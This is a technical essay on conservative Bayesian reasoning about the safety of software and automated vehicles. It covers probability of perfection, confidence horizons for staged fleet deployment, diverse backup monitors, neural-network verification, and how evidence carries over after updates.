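Suppose a reactor's protection system will face 100 real emergencies in its lifetime and has passed 1,000 simulated ones without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure probability x could still be as high as 1 in 330, which would give it a 26% chance of failing at least once in the 100 emergencies. The plant's owner only needs to know how likely the system is to get through those emergencies. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, therefore ask whether the next m trials will pass without a failure, instead of whether x is below some bound b. In this example, they find that an assessor who was 90% confident before the test that the software had no dangerous faults can put the chance of a failure-free lifetime above 95%, and their method guarantees 99.6%.

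A claim about a limited future is often easier to support because the assessor doesn't have to tell one tiny failure rate from another. Over 100 emergencies, a system with a failure rate x of 1 in a million and one with x of 1 in a billion will both almost certainly succeed. The probability of perfection, written P, helps even more, because a system without faults never fails however long it runs. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands. To be 90% sure of no accident using a bound on x, the assessor would have to show that x is at most 1 in 100,000. A P of 90% gives the same assurance directly.

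Strigini and Povyakalo also apply the idea to aircraft software. Aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours is a numerical version of the requirement that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. They argue that 90% confidence in perfection would satisfy this requirement by itself. They concede that few people would accept the argument if the other 10% might mean software that fails on one flight in a hundred. The assessor also needs evidence that faulty software would fail rarely, and a modest amount of failure-free operation can provide it.

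### The worst case for the next m trials

Assume that the assessor can defend a value of P and nothing else about the prior. A perfect system is certain to pass every trial, so after n clean trials the chance of m more is

[P + (1 − P) · E((1 − x)^(n+m))] / [P + (1 − P) · E((1 − x)ⁿ)],

where E stands for the average over all the failure rates that an imperfect system might have. The assessor knows neither average, but they are related. Let u be the average in the denominator, which is the chance that an imperfect system would have produced the clean record, and let r = m/n be the length of the future relative to the past. Since (1 − x)^(n+m) equals (1 − x)ⁿ raised to the power 1 + r, the average in the numerator is at least u^(1+r). This follows from a general rule that the average of such a power is never less than the same power of the average. The two are equal when every imperfect system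 has the same failure rate.

The worst prior therefore has only two points, perfection and one other failure rate, and the guaranteed chance of m further successes is the minimum of

(P + (1 − P)u^(1+r)) / (P + (1 − P)u)

over all u between 0 and 1. If u is close to 0, an imperfect system would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record removes most of the doubt. If u is close to 1, an imperfect system fails so rarely that it will probably survive the next m trials too. The minimum lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

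(1 + r)u^r + r · ((1 − P)/P) · u^(1+r) = 1,

and at that point the guaranteed chance is (1 + r)u^r. Salako and Muhammad obtain the same answer as a special case of their theorem about several intervals.

For P = 0.9 and a future five times as long as the past, the condition becomes

6u⁵ + (5/9)u⁶ = 1.

The solution is u ≈ 0.690, and the guaranteed chance is 6u⁵ ≈ 0.94. The most damaging imperfect system therefore had a 69% chance of passing the first n trials. If n is 1,000, its failure probability is about 1 in 2,700 per trial.

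The result depends only on P and the ratio r, so a thousand clean trials support a claim about the next 5,000 exactly as strongly as a million support a claim about the next 5 million. The guarantee never falls below P, because the numerator is at least P and the denominator is at most 1. It is 90.5% when P = 0.9 and the future is 100 times as long as the past. By contrast, under the flat prior used earlier to represent ignorance, the chance of survival falls toward zero as the future gets longer.

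When the future is as long as the past, r = 1 and the guarantee simplifies to

2√P / (1 + √P).

This gives 83% for P = 0.5, 97% for P = 0.9, and exactly 50% for P = 1/9, which matches the result from the flat prior. An assessor who is only 11% confident that the system is perfect can therefore guarantee as high a probability of another failure-free run of the same length as someone who assumed the flat prior.

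Strigini and Povyakalo compare this worst case with a uniform distribution over the failure rates of imperfect systems, the same assumption that earlier made a small chance of perfection look so convincing. With P = 0.9 and 1,000 clean trials, the uniform distribution gives about a 1 in 11,000 chance of at least one failure in the next 5,000 trials. In the worst case, the chance is 6 in 100, more than 600 times higher.

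### The confidence horizon

A regulator may want to fix the acceptable risk first and then ask how much operation to allow. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use the term confidence horizon for the amount of future operation, m = rn, for which the required probability of no mishap holds. They developed the method for automated vehicles, which would have to drive too many miles to show a very low accident rate in advance. An earlier version, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), describes the aim as "more moderate, but useful, confidence".

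A mishap here is an accident caused by the design of the self-driving function. Accidents caused by a burst tyre or another driver's recklessness don't count, because even perfect software could not rule them out.

If P is 0.92 and the regulator requires a 95% chance of no mishap, r is 5. After 100 vehicle-months without a mishap, the regulator can allow another 500. If those also pass safely, the record grows to 600 vehicle-months and the horizon to 3,000. Each stage provides evidence for a larger one, as long as the system and its conditions of use stay the same. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* uses this argument to explain why aircraft software certification works in practice. A new type enters service with few aircraft, so flight tests need to support confidence in only the first six months or so. Those months then support confidence in the next six, when more aircraft are flying. If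 something goes wrong, the operators ground the fleet and fix the problem, as they did with the Boeing 787.

Rushby thinks the argument needs P above 0.9. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set P at 95% and conclude that a system with n failure-free hours is likely to complete another 10n without failure. The formula gives at least a 96% chance of this.

The total risk across all stages is limited because, before operation begins, the chance that the system will ever have a mishap is at most 1 − P. With P = 0.92, a programme of twenty stages, each approved at 95%, has a total risk of at most 8%.

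### From vehicle-months to calendar time

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner than a fixed one. If the fleet's size is constant, operation is proportional to time, so t years without a mishap give a horizon of r·t years. With r = 5, two safe months cover the other ten months of a one-year trial, and five safe years would cover the remaining 25 years of a fleet's planned 30-year life.

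Now suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate. The fleet grows in proportion to time, and its total operation grows in proportion to t². The horizon h ends when total operation reaches 1 + r times its present amount:

(t + h)² = (1 + r)t², so h = (√(1 + r) − 1) · t.

For r = 5, the horizon h is 1.45t, so one safe year supports confidence in nearly a year and a half. The production rate cancels out, so a factory making 10,000 cars a year has the same horizon in years as one making ten.

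Successful products often grow faster than this. Bishop and colleagues don't give a formula for exponential growth, but the same reasoning provides one. If the fleet grows in proportion to e^(gt), its total operation soon does too, and

e^(g(t+h)) = (1 + r)e^(gt), so h = ln(1 + r)/g.

The horizon does not depend on the time t, so it stays the same however long the fleet runs without a mishap. For a fleet that doubles every year, g is ln 2, and r = 5 gives a horizon of 2.6 years. If the fleet doubles every six months, the horizon is 1.3 years.

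The table gives the prior confidence in perfection that Bishop and colleagues calculate for each horizon, with the exponential case added.

| Horizon, constant fleet (multiple of past time) | Horizon, linear growth (multiple of past time) | Horizon, fleet doubling yearly | P needed for 90% | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.05 | 6.7 years | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
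| 10 | 2.32 | 3.5 years | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 2.6 years | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 years | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1 year | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.095 | 3.2 months | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 0.020 | 3 weeks | 0.0092 | 0.071 | 0.53 |

In the top row, P is almost equal to the confidence required, so the record adds very little. It adds much more over short horizons. An assessor whose prior belief in perfection is below 1% can still be 90% confident that the system will run without failure for one twenty-fifth as long as it already has.

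A sudden rise in production shortens the horizon immediately. For a fleet that has grown at a constant rate for five years, with r = 5, the horizon is 7.2 years. If a second identical factory opens, the horizon drops to 5.8 years. If production quadruples, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes about three more mishap-free years to recover. A manufacturer that plans to expand should include the extra vehicles in the calculation before they are built, because they will shorten the horizon.

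The drop can be much larger when a small pilot turns into mass production. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles that run for 24 months without a mishap, which gives 120 vehicle-months of experience and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. That horizon would last ten years for the same five vehicles, but only about ten months once a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month. The drop is smaller if the manufacturer adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, because the horizon then never falls below 15.4 months.

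### If the system is only nearly perfect

Few engineers would claim a substantial probability that software based on machine learning has no dangerous faults at all. They may have better grounds for prior confidence θ that x meets a small engineering goal ε. The worst prior again puts all of θ exactly at ε. Let v be the chance that a doubtful system would have passed the first n trials, divided by the chance (1 − ε)ⁿ for a system at ε. The expression to minimise becomes

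(1 − ε)^m · (θ + (1 − θ)v^(1+r)) / (θ + (1 − θ)v).

The fraction is the same as in the perfect case, with θ replacing P and v replacing u. The guarantee is therefore the earlier one multiplied by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a system with failure probability ε per trial passes the next m trials.

With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 clean trials, the guarantee for the next 5,000 is 94% if ε is zero, 93.5% if ε is 1 in a million, and 89% if ε is 1 in 100,000. The assessor can treat ε as zero as long as mε is small, and Bishop and colleagues suggest doing this early in a system's life.

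Over longer futures, the guarantee falls towards zero as m increases, because even a system with failure probability ε will eventually fail. More failure-free operation cannot raise the guarantee above (1 − ε)^m, just as no record could support a bound stricter than the engineering goal. Bishop and colleagues expect developers to collect other evidence while the fleet runs, such as further simulation and proofs of particular safety properties, which might justify a smaller ε or a larger θ.

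### A mine and a mass market

The method works best for a small fleet that does a well-understood job on a closed site, such as heavy trucks in an open-face mine. Bishop and colleagues point out that such vehicles often have a separate safety monitor that can override the main controls. A monitor that brakes when the vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle too quickly has a simple task, at least in principle, so engineers might verify it thoroughly enough to defend a high P even if the driving software is too complex to verify that well. The owner can also leave the design unchanged for years, and the fleet's total operation is small enough that it is reasonable to expect a lifetime without a mishap. In their example of a mining-type fleet that grows over 16 years, the horizon already extends beyond the last vehicle's retirement when the fleet is still early in its life.

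A car for the general public is a much harder case. A monitor would have to recognise dangers that develop in complicated traffic, and it could not brake at every doubtful moment without making passengers late. The size of the fleet also makes any claim of no mishaps harder to support. A million cars that each drive 12,000 miles a year cover 12 billion miles. Even at a hundredth of the human death rate used in the RAND study, the fleet would average 1.3 deaths a year and have only a 27% chance of a year without one. Such a fleet would be far safer than human drivers, but no prior confidence could justify a promise of zero deaths.

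For these cars, Bishop and colleagues apply the method only to early testing. In their example, simulation and track tests give a developer 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most 1 in 100 million kilometres. The developer requires a 90% chance of no mishap, so r is about 3. Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. After one safe month with one car, the developer can run three cars for a month, and then nine. After three months, the cars have completed 13 vehicle-months, which gives a horizon of 39 more, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. The small accident rate the developer allows for adds only about 1% to the risk over the first 100 vehicle-months, so ignoring it makes little difference at this stage.

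These 13 vehicle-months amount to 130,000 kilometres, which is almost no evidence about a rate of one accident per 100 million kilometres. The worst case for the next 39 vehicle-months falls within the 20% chance that the cars miss that rate. In it, they have an accident about every 260,000 kilometres, nearly 400 times the rate the developer hopes for. The 90% guarantee comes mostly from the developer's initial 80% confidence.

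A later expansion can also expose the cars to conditions that the test never covered. For example, one test car cannot drive in all the regions where a national fleet will operate.

### Early deployment is a bet on P

Before the first trial there is no record, so the guaranteed chance of no mishap is exactly P, however long the system operates. A regulator who requires a 95% chance of no mishap and accepts P = 0.92 therefore cannot approve the first stage by that rule. Either somebody must accept a risk of up to 8%, or the developer must begin where a mishap would hurt nobody, such as on a closed track. In the test-car example, the first month on the road carries a risk of up to 20%, twice the limit for every later stage.

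After that, the amount of permitted operation can grow very quickly. With r = 5, each stage multiplies total operation by six, so nine stages take a system from one vehicle-hour to 10 million. The first few stages involve so little driving that they would expose only a very dangerous vehicle. If P is too high, the error affects every approval. An assessor who uses P = 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.5 will report a 94% chance of no failures over a future period five times as long as the past, when the correct guarantee is 65%.

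Engineers have made mistakes of this kind with expensive, carefully checked systems. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

The possibility of a mistaken safety claim can dominate the risk at the start of operation. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks his audience to suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, while the other 10% have one of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new type with no further information faces a risk of up to

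0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 1 in 1,000,

which is 10,000 times the certified figure. Making the certified figure stricter would hardly change this, because nearly all the risk comes from the types for which the claim is wrong. Strigini recommends a backup claim, a weaker bound that rests on separate evidence and would hold even if the main claim failed. If the assessor could be sure that even a wrongly certified type had an accident probability of at most 1 in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

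Safe operation reduces the risk too, but slowly. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider an assessor who is 80% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 missions. After 1,000 missions without an accident, the worst-case risk on the next one is still 1 in 10,000, ten times the claimed limit.

For automated vehicles, other people on the road bear much of this early risk without having agreed to it. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), an abstract for a talk on testing, argues that relying on arguments from "probably perfect" software exposes them to undue risk, as do phased releases of updates. The talk's slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), add that testing without a driver is unsafe and that starting small doesn't fix this. The talk proposes building confidence through the safety case, the structured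 argument and evidence that a vehicle is safe, instead of through miles driven.

The objection is correct that a short run without mishaps cannot justify the risk of the run itself. But the confidence-horizon calculation isn't meant to justify that risk. It takes P as an explicit input, and the safety case is the natural place to defend P. Once a regulator has accepted P, the calculation limits how fast a fleet may grow. It cannot determine whether a 5% chance of killing someone is acceptable, and it treats one mishap the same as ten. A company that has to pay compensation after each accident, for instance, also needs to know how many to expect.

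### When a mishap occurs

A mishap caused by the system's design shows that the system isn't perfect, and the assessor hasn't defended any claim about how often an imperfect system fails. Under one of the permitted priors, an imperfect system fails almost every time, so the guaranteed chance of further safe operation falls to zero, even if the system passed a million trials before the mishap.

Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because it matches how people treat a product they believed free of design faults. After a mishap, the operation that the horizon permitted is no longer justified, so the decision-maker should suspend it while engineers look for the cause. If they find that the design did not cause the mishap, the original argument can stand. If they find a design fault, they can try to show that it causes failures rarely enough to be acceptable, which requires a new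 argument about x. They can also repair the fault, but the repaired system is a new product that needs its own prior.

An early accident is a strong warning even for a system that nobody expected to be perfect. If a car meets a target of one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, it has at most a 0.1% chance of having one in its first 100,000. A later accident is much less clear evidence, because a car exactly at the target has about a 10% chance of an accident within 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million. An accident after 10 million kilometres could therefore mean that an acceptable car was unlucky, or that a car with ten times the target accident rate had been lucky until then. The confidence horizon is zero in both cases, so it cannot help the regulator tell which car is on the road.

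## Where could prior confidence in a learned system come from?

An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference doesn't have to specify a full prior distribution, but still has to supply either θ, the prior confidence that the system meets its engineering goal, or P, the probability that it has no dangerous faults. The table shows how much depends on θ in the vehicle example, where the goal is a hundredth of the human death rate and the claim is that, with 95% confidence, the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers.

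| Prior confidence in the goal (θ) | Death-free miles needed | Factor by which those miles raise the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million | 19 |
| 70% | 194 million | 8.1 |
| 90% | 69 million | 2.1 |
| 94% | 18 million | 1.2 |

Raising the prior confidence θ from 90% to 94% reduces the required driving by 51 million miles, which RAND's hypothetical fleet would need more than two years to drive. Yet it is hard to think of evidence that would justify 94% rather than 90%.

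Zhao and colleagues expect θ to come from the history of similar systems, from verification of the vehicle's safety subsystems and from simulation. They developed these ideas from work on conventional software, and some of them work much less well when a neural network drives the vehicle.

### The record of similar systems

The most direct evidence would be the success rate of earlier systems that passed similar checks, meaning the fraction that turned out after long use to be free of safety faults. By the rule of succession, eight successes in eight attempts justify 90% confidence in the ninth system, and 15 in 15 justify 94% in the sixteenth.

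It is difficult to know which earlier systems succeeded. Showing with 95% confidence that one vehicle type met the hundredfold goal would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, and the assessor needs eight such types. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even with a long history, an assessor cannot distinguish systems with no design faults from systems whose faults cause failures extremely rarely.

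A success rate also describes a group, and the new system may be an exception. Strigini (2025) makes this point about airliners in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list. American regulators can see in retrospect that most large types have had few accidents. When they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be like most others or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

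*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* bases prior confidence in safety-critical software on the operating experience of previous similar systems. What counts as similar is less clear for learned systems. Two driving networks may share an architecture and a development team but differ in their training data, and nobody can say in advance whether that difference matters.

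### Possible perfection

The idea of a probability of perfection came from Sizewell B, where either the protection software or its simpler hardware backup can shut the reactor down. Nobody thought it plausible that the software's roughly 100,000 lines of code were faultless, but the hard-wired backup might have no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, turned this difference into a general argument. If two ordinary channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, an assessor cannot multiply the figures and claim 1 in a million, because a demand that is difficult for one channel is often difficult for the other. The assessor can multiply if one figure is a probability of imperfection. Let p_A be the chance that the main channel fails on a demand, and p_B the chance that the backup is imperfect. Both channels can fail together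 only if the main one fails and the backup is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(main fails and backup is imperfect) = p_A · p_B.

The multiplication works because the backup's imperfection does not change from one demand to the next. For someone who already knows p_A, learning that the backup has a fault gives no information about whether the main channel will fail on a given demand.

In practice, assessors know neither number exactly, and a misunderstanding of what the plant needs could spoil both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a further probability, C, that such a shared fault exists, and assume that the system would then certainly fail. The bound becomes roughly

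C + P_A · P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates. With 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B, it comes to 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later extended the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

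To support a low P_B, Littlewood and Rushby would want a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the software satisfies it, and failure-free tests. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for suitable software and cite the good record of aircraft software developed to the strictest standards.

Engineers cannot produce this evidence for a large neural network. They have no formal specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so they cannot prove that the network recognizes one correctly. Networks also make mistakes in testing. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure during the final tests invalidates the claim of perfection, and that the developers must then replace the whole channel. An image classifier that gets 99.9% of its test images right has already failed by that standard if any of its mistakes could cause an accident.

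### A simple monitor around the network

An assessor can base P on a simple safety monitor that overrides the network, as with the mining trucks, provided that a perfect monitor would catch every dangerous decision and always prevent the harm.

Littlewood and Rushby derive a bound for this arrangement too. The rate of dangerous decisions that get past the monitor is at most

M + F_A · P_B,

where F_A is the rate at which the main system makes such decisions, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M covers failures of anything the two share, such as sensors. Suppose the network makes a dangerous decision every 10,000 miles and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Leaving M aside, the bound is one undetected dangerous decision per 10 million miles. This is an average over the assessor's uncertainty. The assessor is 99.9% sure that there will be none at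 all, and allows a 0.1% chance that the monitor misses them all and one gets through every 10,000 miles.

Two aircraft incidents show what can go wrong even when a monitor works as designed. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled. While the pilots were trying to recover, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second, which a monitor on one of its data connections treated as impossible. The monitor registered a fault and triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main flight displays. In 2005, an Airbus A340 over Europe lost two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

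They conclude that the concept of perfection does not suit the choice of what to monitor, because a sign of danger may be reliable in most situations and misleading in a few. The assessor therefore has to estimate how often it misleads. A vehicle's monitor has the same weakness. Engineers might prove that it brakes whenever the laser sensor reports an object closer than a set distance, but the proof would not show that the sensor reports every pedestrian in heavy rain.

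False alarms also limit how cautious a monitor can be, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a false alarm could do serious harm, the monitor might need a probability of imperfection as low as 1 in a million for that type of failure. Strigini points out in the talk slides *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that a monitor's benefit also depends on which dangerous situations the main system gets into, which designers cannot easily predict for a network.

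An assessor who doubts that the monitor is perfect can try to measure how often it fails, but this takes detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a monitor that makes 50,000 decisions to allow or override the car's plans, with two missed dangers and two false alarms. If the log recorded only the total of four errors, the monitor might have missed anywhere from zero to four dangers. Even two missed dangers could be a poor result, because if only 100 of the 50,000 decisions required an override, the monitor missed one danger in 50.

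It can also be hard to tell whether an override was necessary, because nobody sees what the car would have done without it. Engineers have to simulate that, and the result depends on their model. Salako and Muhammad find that records without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

### Verifying the network itself

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes applying CBI directly to the network. It sketches how the prior confidence θ could come from robustness verification, in which a tool tries to prove that changing an input by less than a chosen amount never alters the network's answer.

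Their illustration uses inputs that lie along a line. Each verified input has a safe stretch on either side of it, and ε is the share of the line outside every safe stretch. If all points on the line are equally likely to come up in use, the network's failure probability, x, is at most ε. The assessor can't be certain of this, because the tool may have a bug, or two neighbouring inputs may need different answers. If the assessor puts the doubt at 1 − θ, they have confidence θ that x is at most ε, which is the statement CBI needs.

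Zhao and colleagues give no value of θ for a real network. They call justifying one rigorously an open challenge, and argue that every safety case faces the same problem. They expect assessors will need expert judgement and a collection of past networks developed in similar ways.

Keeping ε small is also harder in higher dimensions than in the one-dimensional example. A hundred stretches, each 1% of the line, cover it. Covering a square with cells 1% wide takes 10,000 cells, and even a tiny grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions. No tool could cover all of that space, but only the inputs that occur in use need to be covered. An assessor could collect new inputs from the operational profile and check whether they fall inside the verified regions. About 30,000 in a row would have to fall inside to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1 in 10,000 fall outside. Verified regions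 are usually so small that most new photographs would probably fall outside all of them, and ε would then be close to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also adapt the idea of possible perfection. They divide a network's error into a part due to its design, a part due to imperfect training, and a remainder that no classifier could avoid, such as error from people disagreeing about the correct label. A perfect network, in their sense, has only the unavoidable error. Confidence that a network is perfect in this sense is therefore a value of θ, with ε equal to the unavoidable error. If that error were 1 in 1,000 images, CBI could not support a claim of a lower failure rate.

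### Simulation and supervised driving

Simulation provides far more miles than road testing. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If a simulator reproduced real driving exactly and a car drove 10 billion miles in it without a death, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 deaths per 10 billion miles, about 1/36 of the rate for human drivers.

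More simulated miles do not reduce doubts about the simulator. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that it includes every important hazard, and the simulated record is long enough to settle the matter if it does. Then

θ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (confidence in the car if the simulator is inadequate).

For θ to reach 90%, the assessor needs 50% confidence in the car even if the simulator is inadequate. That confidence must come from other evidence, such as verification of the safety monitor.

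Driving with a human supervisor exposes the car to real hazards, but a record without deaths shows only that the car and the supervisor are safe together. To learn about the car alone, engineers have to examine each takeover and estimate what would have happened if the supervisor had not intervened. Salako and Muhammad cite researchers who have done this with data from public roads, in some cases also modelling how other road users might have reacted.

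Assessors must also avoid counting the same miles twice. In the vehicle example, 69 million death-free miles raise confidence from 90% to 95%. An assessor who then used 95% as the starting point and counted those miles again would report 97.6%.

### An underwater robot

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) applied CBI to an underwater robot that finds and turns valves. They modelled a mission as steps between states such as searching for the valves, working in muddy water, and catastrophic failure. They assumed 90% confidence that the robot could never fail catastrophically while in muddy water, and used CBI to find the highest average failure probability consistent with that belief.

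The method was tested on simulated missions in which the true probability of catastrophic failure was 1 in 100,000 for each step in muddy water. After 49 missions, its estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the true value. The estimated chance of a catastrophic failure on the next mission was between 0.08% and 0.16%.

The estimate was cautious at that point but would probably not have stayed cautious. With 90% prior confidence, their formula gives about 0.041/n after n steps in muddy water without a catastrophe. This falls below the true value after about 4,100 steps, and the simulated robot has a 96% chance of getting that far without a catastrophe. It has a 61% chance of completing 50,000 steps without one, at which point the estimate would be 12 times too low.

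The mathematics is correct, because the prior allowed a 10% chance that the robot was imperfect, as this one was. CBI gives the worst conclusion consistent with the assessor's beliefs, but that conclusion can still be more favourable than the truth. Zhao and colleagues chose the 90% for a stylised example of how to use such a figure, so their experiment doesn't show how to obtain one.

### Can anyone judge these probabilities?

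The early Space Shuttle and Ariane 5 software showed that expensive verification does not guarantee a safe system. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* adds that people would not start operating a critical system unless they were confident in it, so developers' confidence is poor evidence of safety. If developers of bad systems are as confident at launch as developers of good ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and their confidence should not change an assessor's mind. The assessor needs to see the evidence behind that confidence, such as what independent reviewers found and whether the proofs apply to the final code.

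Strigini, who helped to develop CBI, writes in his 2025 mailing-list message that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence that was possible before it. His slides describe the prior claims that automated vehicles would need as "not commonly believable as of now".

He defends the method because it makes people state their assumptions and argue for them. Suppose an official approves a fleet after 20 million miles without a death and claims 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Under the CBI formula, that claim requires about 94% prior confidence in the hundredfold goal, unless the official can defend some further belief about the prior. Critics can then ask what justifies the 94%. An official who cited only good engineering and a clean record would be relying on a similar judgement, but critics would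 have no figure to challenge.

An assessor can also break a stated figure into parts that specialists can examine separately. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the monitor checks for the wrong signs of danger, a 3% chance that its sensors are inadequate and a 2% chance that the proof does not match the installed code. The chance of at least one of these problems cannot exceed 10%, even if they are related, so P is at least 90% if the list is complete. The calculation leaves out any problem nobody thought of. For example, the designers of the A300's monitor might never have listed a real roll of more than 40 degrees per second.

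The best check on an assessor's prior confidence would be calibration. If an assessor gives many systems a 90% chance of meeting their goals, about nine in ten should meet them. Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012 that nobody had experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they had little idea what values assessors would give. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) calculates how failure-free operation should raise a probability of perfection, but does not claim that its numbers are realistic.

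To check calibration by distinguishing an assessor who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time, a test at the 5% significance level needs results from about 70 systems to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the vehicle goal, each of the 70 results would require billions of miles. If the assessor claims that a system is perfect, no amount of safe operation can prove the claim, so the only conclusive result would be a failure.

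Companies that run AI assistants could do this for more modest goals. Before each release, an assessor might predict whether the new version will make a serious error in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 30,000 conversations without a serious error would support the prediction at 95% confidence, if somebody checked them properly. A company with frequent releases could collect 70 results within a few years and find out how often its assessors are right when they say they are 90% confident. Those results would be much weaker evidence of how well the same assessors judge failures that happen once in a billion conversations.

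## What remains of the claim after an update, a move or a failure?

Suppose the billing assistant has handled 10,000 requests without a serious error when its provider replaces the underlying model. The new version then handles 500 requests, again without a serious error. An assessor who keeps the whole record counts 10,500 clean requests, and the rule of three puts the new version's failure rate below 1 in 3,500. An assessor who discards the old record has only 500 requests, which give a limit of 1 in 167.

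An assessor who keeps the record after an update assumes only that the update did not make the assistant worse. If the old version had a higher failure rate, it was even less likely to complete 10,000 requests without a failure, so the limit still holds for the new one. An assessor who discards the record assumes that the old version's behaviour has no bearing on the new version's. This is cautious when the record is clean, but the assessor can then lose nearly all the evidence because of a trivial change. It is not cautious after a failure, because the assessor discards the failure too.

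The main safety standard, IEC 61508, leans towards discarding the old record after a change. It accepts "proven in use" arguments, which support a claim about a system by pointing to its successful operation elsewhere, only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, object that small changes rarely ruin a system, so the old record is still relevant, only a little less so. It is hard to determine how much relevance the record loses.

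A move to new users or a new city changes the operational profile but not the software, so the old limit on x can sometimes be adjusted directly. Since x is the total frequency of the situations in which the system fails, it can at most double if no situation becomes more than twice as common. The limit from 10,000 clean requests would then rise from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 1,700. This reasoning gives no limit when the new profile contains situations that the old one lacked, such as snow for a car tested only in Phoenix.

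### Confidence that the new version is no worse

An assessor usually has good but imperfect reasons to think that a change did no harm. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to this case in their 2020 paper on automated vehicles. Call the old version (or city) A and the new one B, with failure rates x_A and x_B. The assessor defends two statements:

P(x_A ≤ ε) = θ and P(x_B ≤ x_A) = φ.

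The assessor starts with the usual prior confidence that the old version, A, meets its engineering goal, and with some confidence that the new version, B, is no worse than A. After n_A failure-free miles on A and n_B on B, the assessor wants to claim that B's failure rate, x_B, is at most b.

The worst-case prior now has three points, each a pair of failure rates:

- With probability φ + θ − 1, both versions are exactly at the goal ε.
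- With probability 1 − θ, both versions just miss the bound b.
- With probability 1 − φ, the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses b.

In the third case the old version's failure rate is the lowest that the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 1 in 10¹⁵ per mile. A version that good is practically certain to produce a clean record, so the old miles cannot count against this case. The odds in favour of the claim are therefore at least

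(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B) / [(1 − θ)(1 − b)^(n_A + n_B) + (1 − φ)(1 − b)^(n_B)].

If φ + θ is 1 or less, the first point has no probability and the method guarantees nothing.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a fleet with 90% prior confidence in a goal 100 times better than human drivers. Its old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. To make the same claim about the new version, the fleet needs no new miles if φ is 1. It needs about 19 million death-free miles if φ is 0.99, and about 170 million if φ is 0.8. (One sentence in the paper describes the claim as 100 times safer than humans, but the calculation uses the human rate. For φ = 0.8 the formula gives 177 million.)

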